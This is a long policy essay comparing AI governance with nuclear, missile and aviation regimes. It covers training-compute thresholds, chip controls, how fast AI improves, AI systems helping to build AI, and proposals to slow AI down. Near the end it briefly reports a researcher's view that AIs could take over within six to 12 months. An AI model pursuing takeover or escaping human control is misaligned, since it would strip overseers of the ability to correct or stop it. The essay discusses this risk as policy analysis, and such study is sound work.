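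The Carnegie Endowment doubts that a single founding event will end AI's lag. It expects a "regime complex" of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks, like those for climate change. Treaties take so long to negotiate and ratify that progress will at first rely on voluntary agreements, which international organisations can gradually absorb. Carnegie wrote in March 2024 that enthusiasm for one central AI body had faded, but the Finnish and Norwegian call has since revived the idea. If the forecast is right, historians may have to date the AI regime to a decade instead of a year.

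### The technologies missing from the table

The table includes only technologies that eventually acquired a regime, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. It leaves out multiple warheads on missiles (MIRVs), which the United States first flew in 1968. SALT I did not limit them, and a 1993 treaty banning them on land-based missiles never took effect. Their lag is 58 years so far.

Technologies that still have no regime are what statisticians call censored cases, because their lags are known only to exceed some number. Dropping them biases the result. The three first binding agreements in the table came 10, 12 and 15 years after the late starting dates, so the median is 12. Adding MIRVs and one other technology that has gone 30 years without a regime would raise the median to 15 and make the average impossible to calculate. AI is also a censored case, with a lag of at least four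 years from 2022.

The bias can also run the other way. Most technologies have no international regime because nobody thinks they need one, so the lack of a treaty is not a delay. Among the rest, only technologies that governments tried and failed to govern belong in the comparison, and those are hard to list because failed negotiations leave fewer records than treaties do. One candidate is cyberspace, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a cautionary tale of how discord among the major powers can fragment the rules.

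## Rules that age quickly and rules that last

How much a late start matters depends partly on how long the rules last. Nuclear weapons improved very quickly until about 1960, and some of the rules that governments wrote soon afterwards still work. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison were more pessimistic about AI in 2023, arguing that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may have moved on before negotiators finish. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats their argument.

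A durable rule stays effective without amendment as the technology improves. A simple test is whether the rule depends on a quantity that technical progress changes. If governments had capped the weight of bombs in 1945 to limit their destructive power, the cap would have achieved almost nothing by 1960, when a bomb about as heavy as Fat Man could release roughly 1,200 times as much energy.

### Testing the older rules

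The 1963 test ban restricts where tests take place, so advances in bomb design have not made it outdated. The parties have never amended it, though it has lasted partly because it did not ban underground tests.

IAEA inspectors use a fixed unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. In the 1970s the agency set the main figures at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and it still uses them. The figures do depend on bomb design, because better designs need less material. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency should lower them substantially.

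The figures are still useful because physics limits how far the amount of material a bomb needs can fall, and because the agency is mainly looking for states making their first bomb. A beginner's design therefore matters more than the latest American one. Accounting failed in Iraq in the 1980s because Iraq hid sites, not because bombs had improved. An AI inspectorate could not assume that newcomers were decades behind, since anyone can download an open-weight model only months behind the frontier.

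SALT I's limits on missile launchers held as missiles improved, but multiple warheads on each missile let the threat grow anyway. A durable rule therefore has to count something that better technology does not change and that stays linked to the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

The Missile Technology Control Regime applies its strictest controls to missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. This threshold has aged in two ways. The founders chose 500 kg as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead, but chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less. In 1993 the members extended their guidelines to missiles intended for any weapon of mass destruction, whatever their range or payload. The threshold also came to cover large surveillance drones, which the founders did not have in mind. In 2020 the United States announced that it would apply the regime's looser rules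 to drones that fly slower than 800 km/h.

### Agreed Statement D

The negotiators of the 1972 ABM Treaty knew that missile defences might come to use something other than interceptor missiles and radars, such as lasers. In Agreed Statement D, a supplement to the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss specific limits if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared. The statement sets a procedure rather than a numerical limit, so it should have lasted a long time.

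The two sides had not clearly settled what they could do before such a discussion. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence that came to include lasers in space, and in October 1985 his administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test them. The treaty banned developing and testing any space-based ABM system, but it described ABM systems as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that "currently" limited the ban to the technology of 1972. He held that only Agreed Statement D governed anything newer, and that it restricted only deployment.

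Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and most of his former colleagues replied that the word only introduced examples, so the ban covered all space-based systems. Reagan called the broad reading justified but said his programme would keep to the narrow one. Congress then withheld money for tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

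The treaty therefore survived the arrival of the new technology, and the United States left it for other reasons in 2002. But the argument took eight years to settle because the text did not make clear what the parties could do with a new technology until they agreed on limits. Any rule that leaves future inventions to later talks has the same problem.

### How a training threshold goes stale

The main AI thresholds in law are based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The table compares the EU's rule, as given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, with the one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

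| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect | Officials presume that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Smaller models | The Commission can designate them | Not covered |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from officials |

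Legislators like computation as a measure because a developer can calculate it in advance. Under California's law, the officials who review its definitions must aim for simple ones that a company can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A count of operations meets all three criteria fairly well, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

But computation is an input, like the weight of a bomb, and developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. A model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would then have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, cites estimates ranging from three to 60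 times a year. The time a fixed threshold takes to become ten times too high follows from the yearly gain:

years = ln 10 / ln(yearly gain)

If training efficiency triples each year, the computation needed to match a given model falls tenfold in about two years. If efficiency improves sixtyfold each year, the same drop takes less than seven months. Even at the threefold rate, efficiency doubles every seven and a half months, more than twice as fast as the yield-to-weight ratio of nuclear weapons did between 1945 and 1960. EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, with a legal threshold of 10^25 training operations. At the threefold rate, developers in November 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 operations at the time of the deal using only about 4 × 10^23, one twenty-fifth of the threshold.

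Training thresholds also leave out inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model that reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times, can do better without further training. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten and a computer can check its answers, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The gain is much smaller when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

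In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds nothing about inference in the EU's threshold, in a federal American one that has since been revoked, or in Britain's emerging code. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model did more work at the time of use. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further for a particular purpose. California's law adds that computation to the total, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it at typically less than 1% of the original training.

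*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include inference. A legal threshold could hardly include it, because users often decide how long a model runs, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know how long that is.

The EU's threshold misses some capable models, and as training budgets grow, so many models will exceed it that it won't single out the few at the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

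These two faults call for opposite corrections. The EU would have to cut its threshold by about two-thirds every year to keep catching models above a fixed level of danger, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

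California's law is meant to follow the frontier, so officials must recommend changes that keep its definition fitted to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Legislators acknowledged in the same law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

### Controlling chips and power

If algorithms change too fast to regulate, governments could control the physical inputs instead. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips suit this purpose because authorities can detect, count and withhold them. Hatz lists their work among several proposals modelled on controls over nuclear material. Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification in 2023 for lessons about AI and concluded that inspectors could handle the foreseeable difficulties, provided governments prepared in advance.

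A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. That many chips use so much electricity that a large data centre is hard to hide. Barnett describes a regime in which states would move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, ban training runs above a set size, and check each other's compliance.

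*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects that an export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium meets that condition, but chips may not, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. This seems a stronger argument against seeking permanent control than against seeking a delay of some years, which the commentary accepts export controls can provide.

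Algorithmic progress is the more serious problem for durability because it reduces the number of chips a training run needs, so inspectors have to worry about smaller clusters. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one in about eight and a half years. If it grows sixtyfold each year, that would take a little over two years. These long extrapolations are shaky, and one chip might not have enough memory, but Barnett considers the case in which a single consumer chip is enough and concludes that computation-based controls would then probably be unworkable.

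He therefore expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict research on better algorithms, perhaps by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. The IAEA has never needed to restrict physics research to keep its plutonium accounts useful, so controlling the inputs to AI would be far more intrusive than the nuclear model suggests. Controls on large clusters would also do little about a dangerous model that somebody had already published, because running a model takes only a few chips.

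### Regulating results

A performance-based standard sets the result a product must achieve and leaves the method to its maker. The American jet rule of 1957 set such a standard for climbing in hot weather, and new engine designs do not make it obsolete. California's definition of catastrophic risk is also based on results. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Only inflation would change the meaning of these thresholds, by reducing the real value of $1 billion.

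But somebody has to be able to check the result, and nobody knew how to check whether the Comet met Britain's rule on metal fatigue. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked similar. They argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens.

Regulators could instead impose duties once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. The EU's law does this in principle, because a model enters the stricter category by having "high impact capabilities", and 10^25 operations only create a presumption that it has them. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes their capability thresholds for assessing catastrophic risk. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change,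 with reasons, within 30 days. This keeps outdated numbers out of the statute but lets each company choose its own threshold.

A developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. Barnett thinks that is too late for the most dangerous models, because rival states could never be sure that the developer had deleted every copy. European officials are trying to get earlier warning. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal for companies to forecast when a future model may exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. Companies would have an incentive to forecast a late date.

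Testing also takes skilled staff. The Commission gained the power to examine models itself on 2 August 2026, and its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Benchmarks on which models reach top scores within months would add to the unit's work.

Ansari concludes that computation thresholds are still useful as a first filter, with other checks behind them. That filter would work for large new models but could miss a small, capable one. The EU can deal with such a model by designating it individually. However, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document gave low priority to the criteria for designation.

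### Letting experts update the details

Drafters of treaties and laws can put the details that age fastest in an annex that experts can amend without reopening the main text, as ICAO does with its SARPs. The EU has a similar tool in its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which was published in July 2025. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes it as a way to update expectations without changing the law. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

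Decisions remain political even when experts make them. In 1959, seismologists who read the same test data disagreed along national lines, and moving an AI threshold changes which companies bear the costs. An expert body also needs the authority to change the rule. The EU's panel of 60 independent scientists can only advise, and California's officials can only make recommendations.

Uuk argues that the AI Act shows lawmakers can adapt. He works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for stricter rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no rules for these models. His institute and others pointed this out that August, and by December 2023 negotiators had added a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers did respond to the change in technology, but it took them 28 months, and the text was still open for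 negotiation throughout.

Since then the EU has found it harder to adapt. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware improve. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the threshold might quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that by the following April it had still not committed to one, although experts and governments had asked for it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

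The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, not to changes in the models. The amended Act still contains the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. California's officials must make their first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but the legislature need not adopt them.

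## Whether AI's speed differs in degree or in kind

The slow revision of AI thresholds seems to support the common view that AI moves too fast for institutions like those that govern nuclear technology and aviation. People who call AI's speed unprecedented may be making any of three claims:

- AI improves at a higher rate than earlier technologies, on a fair measure.
- AI spreads faster, whether to rivals or to ordinary users.
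- AI's progress feeds on itself, because AI systems help to build better ones.

Faster progress or faster spread is a difference of degree, and governments could in principle respond by working faster. Feedback, in which AI speeds up its own development, could be a difference in kind, because the rate of progress would keep rising and any fixed timetable for making rules would soon be too slow.

Few of the people who say that AI improves faster give a rate. Hatz cites studies for most of the differences she lists between AI and nuclear technology, but none for AI's "unprecedented speed". In her summary, Sepasspour (2023) calls AI's development only fast and uncertain. In Eco-Business' *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?*, Shouqing Zhu, an adviser at the UN Environment Programme, describes an "unprecedented pace" but adds that earlier technologies also forced societies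 to redesign their institutions.

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, judge that the IAEA and ICAO are unable to keep up with AI's progress and that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated and widely accessible. But they compare AI with present-day aviation, which they describe as having little innovation, rather than with aviation in the 1950s.

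The claim about feedback comes mainly from AI developers, who call the process recursive self-improvement. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that a takeoff towards fully automated AI research "is happening". Altman wrote in 2025 that the world had reached a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

### The rates side by side

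The table lists the rates from earlier sections. For missiles, it gives the time CEP took to halve. The row for rivals compares the first Soviet and American fission bombs and ICBMs, the first British and American jets in airline service, and closed and open-weight AI models.

| | Nuclear weapons | Long-range missiles | Jet airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Yield-to-weight ratio | CEP | Cruising speed | Time horizon |
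| Average doubling time | 18 months (1945–60) | 5 to 6 years (1962–86) | 17 years (1935–58, from piston aircraft to jets) | 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| Fastest spell | 3 months (record yield, 1951–52) | 2 years (1962–65) | 7 years (1953–58) | 3 months (since 2024) |
| End of rapid improvement | About 1960 | Slowed after 1965 | 1958 | No sign yet |
| Gap between the first holder and a rival | 49 months | 15 months | 77 months | About 4 months |

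AI's average rate of progress is about four times that of nuclear weapons, the fastest of the other three technologies. Nuclear weapons matched AI's fastest rate during the development of the first hydrogen bombs, but only for 18 months and almost entirely because of the move to fusion. AI has kept up a similar rate for several years without a single jump of that size.

The time horizon is also a generous measure for AI because it doesn't account for how much computing power a model uses, whereas the yield-to-weight ratio accounts for a bomb's weight. The nearest AI equivalent to that ratio is algorithmic efficiency, the ability a developer gets from each unit of training computation.

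Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year (doubling every seven and a half months). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it grows 1.5 times a year for small models (doubling every 20 months) and 2.5 times for the largest (doubling every nine months). A 2026 estimate covering every stage of development is ten times a year (doubling in under four months).

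On the lowest of these estimates, AI has improved a little more slowly than nuclear warheads did between 1945 and 1960. On the highest, it has improved much faster than DNA sequencing, which doubled every ten months and was the fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection. One fairly direct measure is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is nine and a half doublings in seven years, while warheads' yield-to-weight ratio took 15 years to double ten times.

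AI is probably the fastest of the four technologies and may be the fastest on record. Its speed differs in degree, and the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure.

The claim about spread is stronger when it concerns possession, because anyone can download an open-weight model. This looks like a difference in kind from weapons and aircraft, but other software spreads the same way.

AI's spread through the economy is much less unusual. Workers have adopted it about as fast as they did the personal computer, and most use it only occasionally. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

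### Historians who doubt that the present is unusually fast

Some scholars think every generation overestimates how fast its own time is changing. The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology focus on inventions and neglect what people use. Old technologies stay in use for decades, so change looks much slower in a history of use than in a list of inventions.

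Vaclav Smil, who writes on energy and technology, argues that the greatest burst of technical change came in the decades before the First World War, which brought electric power, the internal combustion engine and synthetic ammonia for fertiliser. The economist Robert Gordon similarly argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century after 1870 transformed American life more than the decades since, because some changes, such as bringing electricity and running water into homes, can happen only once.

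These arguments are mainly about how technology affects daily life and living standards. Gordon accepts that computers improved very quickly, but thinks the improvement affected a limited part of life. His view is therefore compatible with a time horizon that doubles every few months, and the survey of executives fits it well so far. His view is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a criminal can use a new model long before it changes the economy.

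Gordon and Edgerton also wrote before ChatGPT, so they could not weigh the possibility that AI would speed up invention itself. Their work is a good reason to distrust the word "unprecedented" when it is based on an impression of the present, but it does not show whether AI research will accelerate.

### AI systems that help to build AI

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in its own development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company rated its research work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

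Claude reached AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings, which are based on internal records such as Slack messages.

OpenAI announced in its September post on research acceleration that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI uses the word "intern" loosely, since by its own data its agents still failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

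Measurements of narrow skills look more dramatic. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another Anthropic study, which covered 129 moments in research, models chose a better next step than the human had in 64% of cases, but Anthropic had picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement.

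None of these figures shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. Anthropic's June 2026 account, *When AI builds itself*, makes this point about public tests and offers evidence from inside the company instead. Tom's Hardware notes that the account does not separate gains due to AI's own help from gains due to more computing power, more data and human researchers.

Evidence on AI's overall pace has changed within months. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In November the METR researchers who had worked inside the company found that its models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post by the campaigner Woodhouse, reports that Anthropic then acknowledged the pace could have doubled. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess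 that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and AI would account for about 0.7 points of the 0.9-point increase. Without AI, Anthropic's progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would have made it roughly 60% faster. That is a large effect, but it rests on a guess and on private data.

Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's June account defined the term as a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Anthropic has not met that definition, since none of its work is at AL5.

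### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway progress. If AI doubles the speed of research once, but each further improvement is harder to find, the extra speed fades unless the better models speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask when these boosts would be large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power.

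They reduce the question to a condition with three factors:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The last factor is how much Epoch's index rises as algorithmic efficiency grows, which is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. With these values, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

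To estimate the actual gain, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit was close to nothing, and Claude Opus 4.8. The estimated gain is therefore ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per index point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably smaller.

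METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With the same formula, those figures give 2–4% a point, so the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam gives an overlapping estimate of 5 to 10 times, but still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold each year instead of threefold, and research effort has still only tripled, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's 9% would then be enough. However, research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

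The gain to researchers per point is also rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The finding that progress does not yet sustain itself is therefore weak evidence about whether it will in 2027.

Sceptics also point to bottlenecks. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress now requires more research spending than the last. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and producing ideas faster does not give them more chips for testing. Data may be another limit. Transformer notes that AI can write mathematics problems and keep the ones with verified answers, but most work outside mathematics and coding cannot be checked this way.

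The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is more like mathematics than the sceptics think. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, in Patel's account, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He expects AI research to follow the same course, because mathematics and AI research both reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left to make. If he is right, the gain per index point could rise suddenly. But checking a proof by computer is much cheaper than training a new model to test an idea.

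Watching how fast AI improves will not settle this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback, shows that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. It could therefore be a mistake to infer a difference in kind from a steep curve, or safety from a steady one.

### Computers that design chips

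People have long used tools to make better tools, and engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a loose definition of recursive self-improvement would cover almost any technology.

The history of chips suggests that such feedback need not cause runaway growth. Chips improved at a high but fairly steady rate while design software kept improving, and sustaining that rate took much more research. Spending by chip makers grew about 200-fold between 1965 and 2004 on Magee's figures, though inflation may account for part of that. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors find that steady improvement takes ever more research effort, which is why their growth did not accelerate by itself.

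Design software is a limited precedent for AI because it took over only some of an engineer's work, and the part left to people determined how fast the whole went. If a job has two halves that take equal time and software makes one of them instant, the job takes half as long, and no further improvement in the software can shorten it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to have "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI cannot help with hold it back.

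The developers claim that AI will eventually do every part of its own development. No earlier technology did that, so we cannot use chips to predict what would happen. But the comparison with chips is fair while people still set the direction and supervise most of the work, as they do at Anthropic.

### The argument that institutions cannot keep up

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sums up a common worry: "Technical progress is measured in months; policy progress, in years." People often move from there to the conclusion that international bodies cannot govern AI. Written out in full, the argument runs:

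1. AI improves faster than earlier technologies did.
2. International rules take years to make.
3. Rules that lag so far behind a technology fail.
4. So bodies like the IAEA or ICAO cannot work for AI.

The rates broadly support the claim that AI is improving faster than the earlier technologies did, though this is less certain for nuclear weapons in the early 1950s than for airliners and missiles. The argument depends on AI's speed being high, whether or not it is unprecedented.

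Most treaties take years, but the time needed to make rules varies a great deal. ICAO takes about two years to produce a new standard, but the American authorities replaced their first jet rule within a year, and negotiators in Moscow agreed the text of the partial test ban in ten days. According to the technology news site The Stack, the UN began consulting on AI in January 2025 and plans a conference in May 2027 to move towards regulation. The Stack calls this unprecedented speed for the UN, but the process would take 28 months and end without a rule. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon would double more than six times in that period.

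Some proposals meant to solve the problem would be no quicker. Afina and Lewis reject the IAEA as a model because AI is intangible, and suggest that the ITU's regularly revised rules would suit AI's fast progress. But the conference that revises the ITU's radio rules meets only every three to four years, so it is slower than ICAO.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that rules fail when they lag behind technology. The IAEA's material quantities and the partial test ban have lasted for decades because they restrict things that advances in bomb design did not change much. The argument therefore shows that governments should avoid AI rules tied to a quantity that changes as AI improves, or find a way to update them, but not that every rule will fail.

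The conclusion also depends on what each body would do. Hausenloy and Dennis think an agency like the IAEA could track a known technology but not one that grows exponentially. They cite the IAEA's coordinated research projects, which take one to two years at best. But those projects support scientific cooperation, and inspectors do not wait for them before visiting a reactor, so their length is weak evidence of how fast an AI inspectorate could work.

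A national certifier has even less need to keep pace, because new designs have to wait for its approval. If governments refused to give an AI authority the same power, the reason would be political reluctance to make companies wait.

The argument from speed would also rule out too many institutions. Hausenloy and Dennis compare four models for an AI body and find a problem with time in all of them. They prefer a scientific panel like the one on climate change, but warn that policy lagged behind the science there too. If slowness ruled out an institution, it would rule out the panel they prefer and most national legislatures.

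Other objections to an IAEA for AI are stronger than the one about speed. Inspectors need something to count, rivals need a reason to join, and developers cannot withdraw a model once they have published it. Slower progress would not remove these difficulties, but it would give governments more time to work on them.

### When a faster rate becomes a different problem

A difference of degree can become one of kind when a quantity passes a threshold, as when a series of small tax rises finally closes a business. AI might pass such a threshold if its capabilities changed several times between the drafting of a rule and the date it took effect. The rule would then describe a technology that was already out of date.

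AI easily meets this criterion. Its time horizon doubles four to six times in the two years ICAO typically takes to adopt a standard, while warhead efficiency in the 1950s doubled a little over once in the same length of time.

The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 are a useful check on the criterion. Nuclear weapons did not meet it, since their yield-to-weight ratio doubled about once after the talks began and then stopped rising. But the negotiators depended on seismology, and their understanding of it changed repeatedly, first with the Hardtack II data, then with Latter's theory of muffled explosions, and later with better earthquake records.

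The technical basis of a treaty changed several times during one negotiation more than sixty years ago. If such change marks a difference in kind, AI is not the first case. The governments eventually avoided the problem by agreeing to a narrower treaty that did not depend on the disputed science.

Another weakness of the criterion is that it depends on the institution as much as on the technology. If regulators cut the rule cycle from two years to four months, AI's time horizon would double about once per cycle, fewer times than warhead efficiency doubled in two years. Since faster rulemaking would remove the difference, it is one of degree.

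By a stricter criterion, AI's speed differs in kind only if no fixed cycle of revising rules would be fast enough. Steady exponential growth doesn't meet this criterion. If a measure doubles every four months, regulators can plan for that, for example by raising or lowering a threshold on a schedule. But suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.2, 2.6 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them would take 4 / (1 − 0.8), or 20 months, in total. A body that revised its rules every two years could miss the whole process. This is the mathematical form of an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. In reality some limit would stop the growth first, but nobody knows where that limit is.

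In 2025, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse proposed a milder thought experiment, in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the 79 months between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test would shrink to eight. Negotiators would have to finish the partial test ban in under six months for it to be as timely as it was, and technology would change as much during ICAO's two-year cycle as it used to in 20 years. Courts, parliaments and every other institution that depends on human deliberation would face the same problem.

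Whether AI meets the strict criterion therefore depends on feedback. Current evidence suggests that AI does not meet it, though the measurements are poor and the feedback is getting stronger.

### Slowing AI down instead

Most proposals for keeping up with AI try to make institutions faster. In 2026 prominent people in the industry began to propose slowing the technology instead. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in a September essay. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, replied that companies would pace AI safely on their own. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

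A statement that Clark reproduced in his newsletter calls more modestly for tools to pace the whole frontier, in case governments need them. According to the statement, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. IFP, an American think tank, proposes tying pacing to automated AI research. Experts would decide in advance which activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing capabilities.

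The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, responded to METR's findings at Anthropic by calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. thezvi thinks very rapid progress in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but warns that some people are overreacting by treating it as the expected course.

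Pacing would directly reduce how much AI changes in the time it takes to make a rule. AI's time horizon would have to grow at about a quarter of its present rate to double no more often in a two-year rule cycle than warhead efficiency did in the 1950s. OpenAI's 2023 idea of a yearly limit on improvement would slow AI in this way, but the existing benchmarks and indexes would be an unreliable basis for a legal limit. IFP's thresholds avoid part of the problem because they are based on what companies do, but they would require inspectors with access to internal records. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such access, but its promise does not bind its competitors.

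A limit on the pace of AI would be an international rule, so it would face the same delays as any other. However, it might need only a few governments. The Next Web (2026) reports the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. These two governments could therefore slow most frontier development, unless better algorithms made smaller clusters sufficient for it.

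The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest precedent for stopping first and negotiating afterwards. It held for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, but it stopped the explosions that seismologists needed to settle their dispute. An AI pause could similarly prevent researchers from studying the most capable models, so its designers would have to decide which experiments may continue. The test-ban negotiators never agreed on how to exempt scientific explosions, and AI negotiators would face the same difficulty because work that makes a model safer often also makes it more useful.
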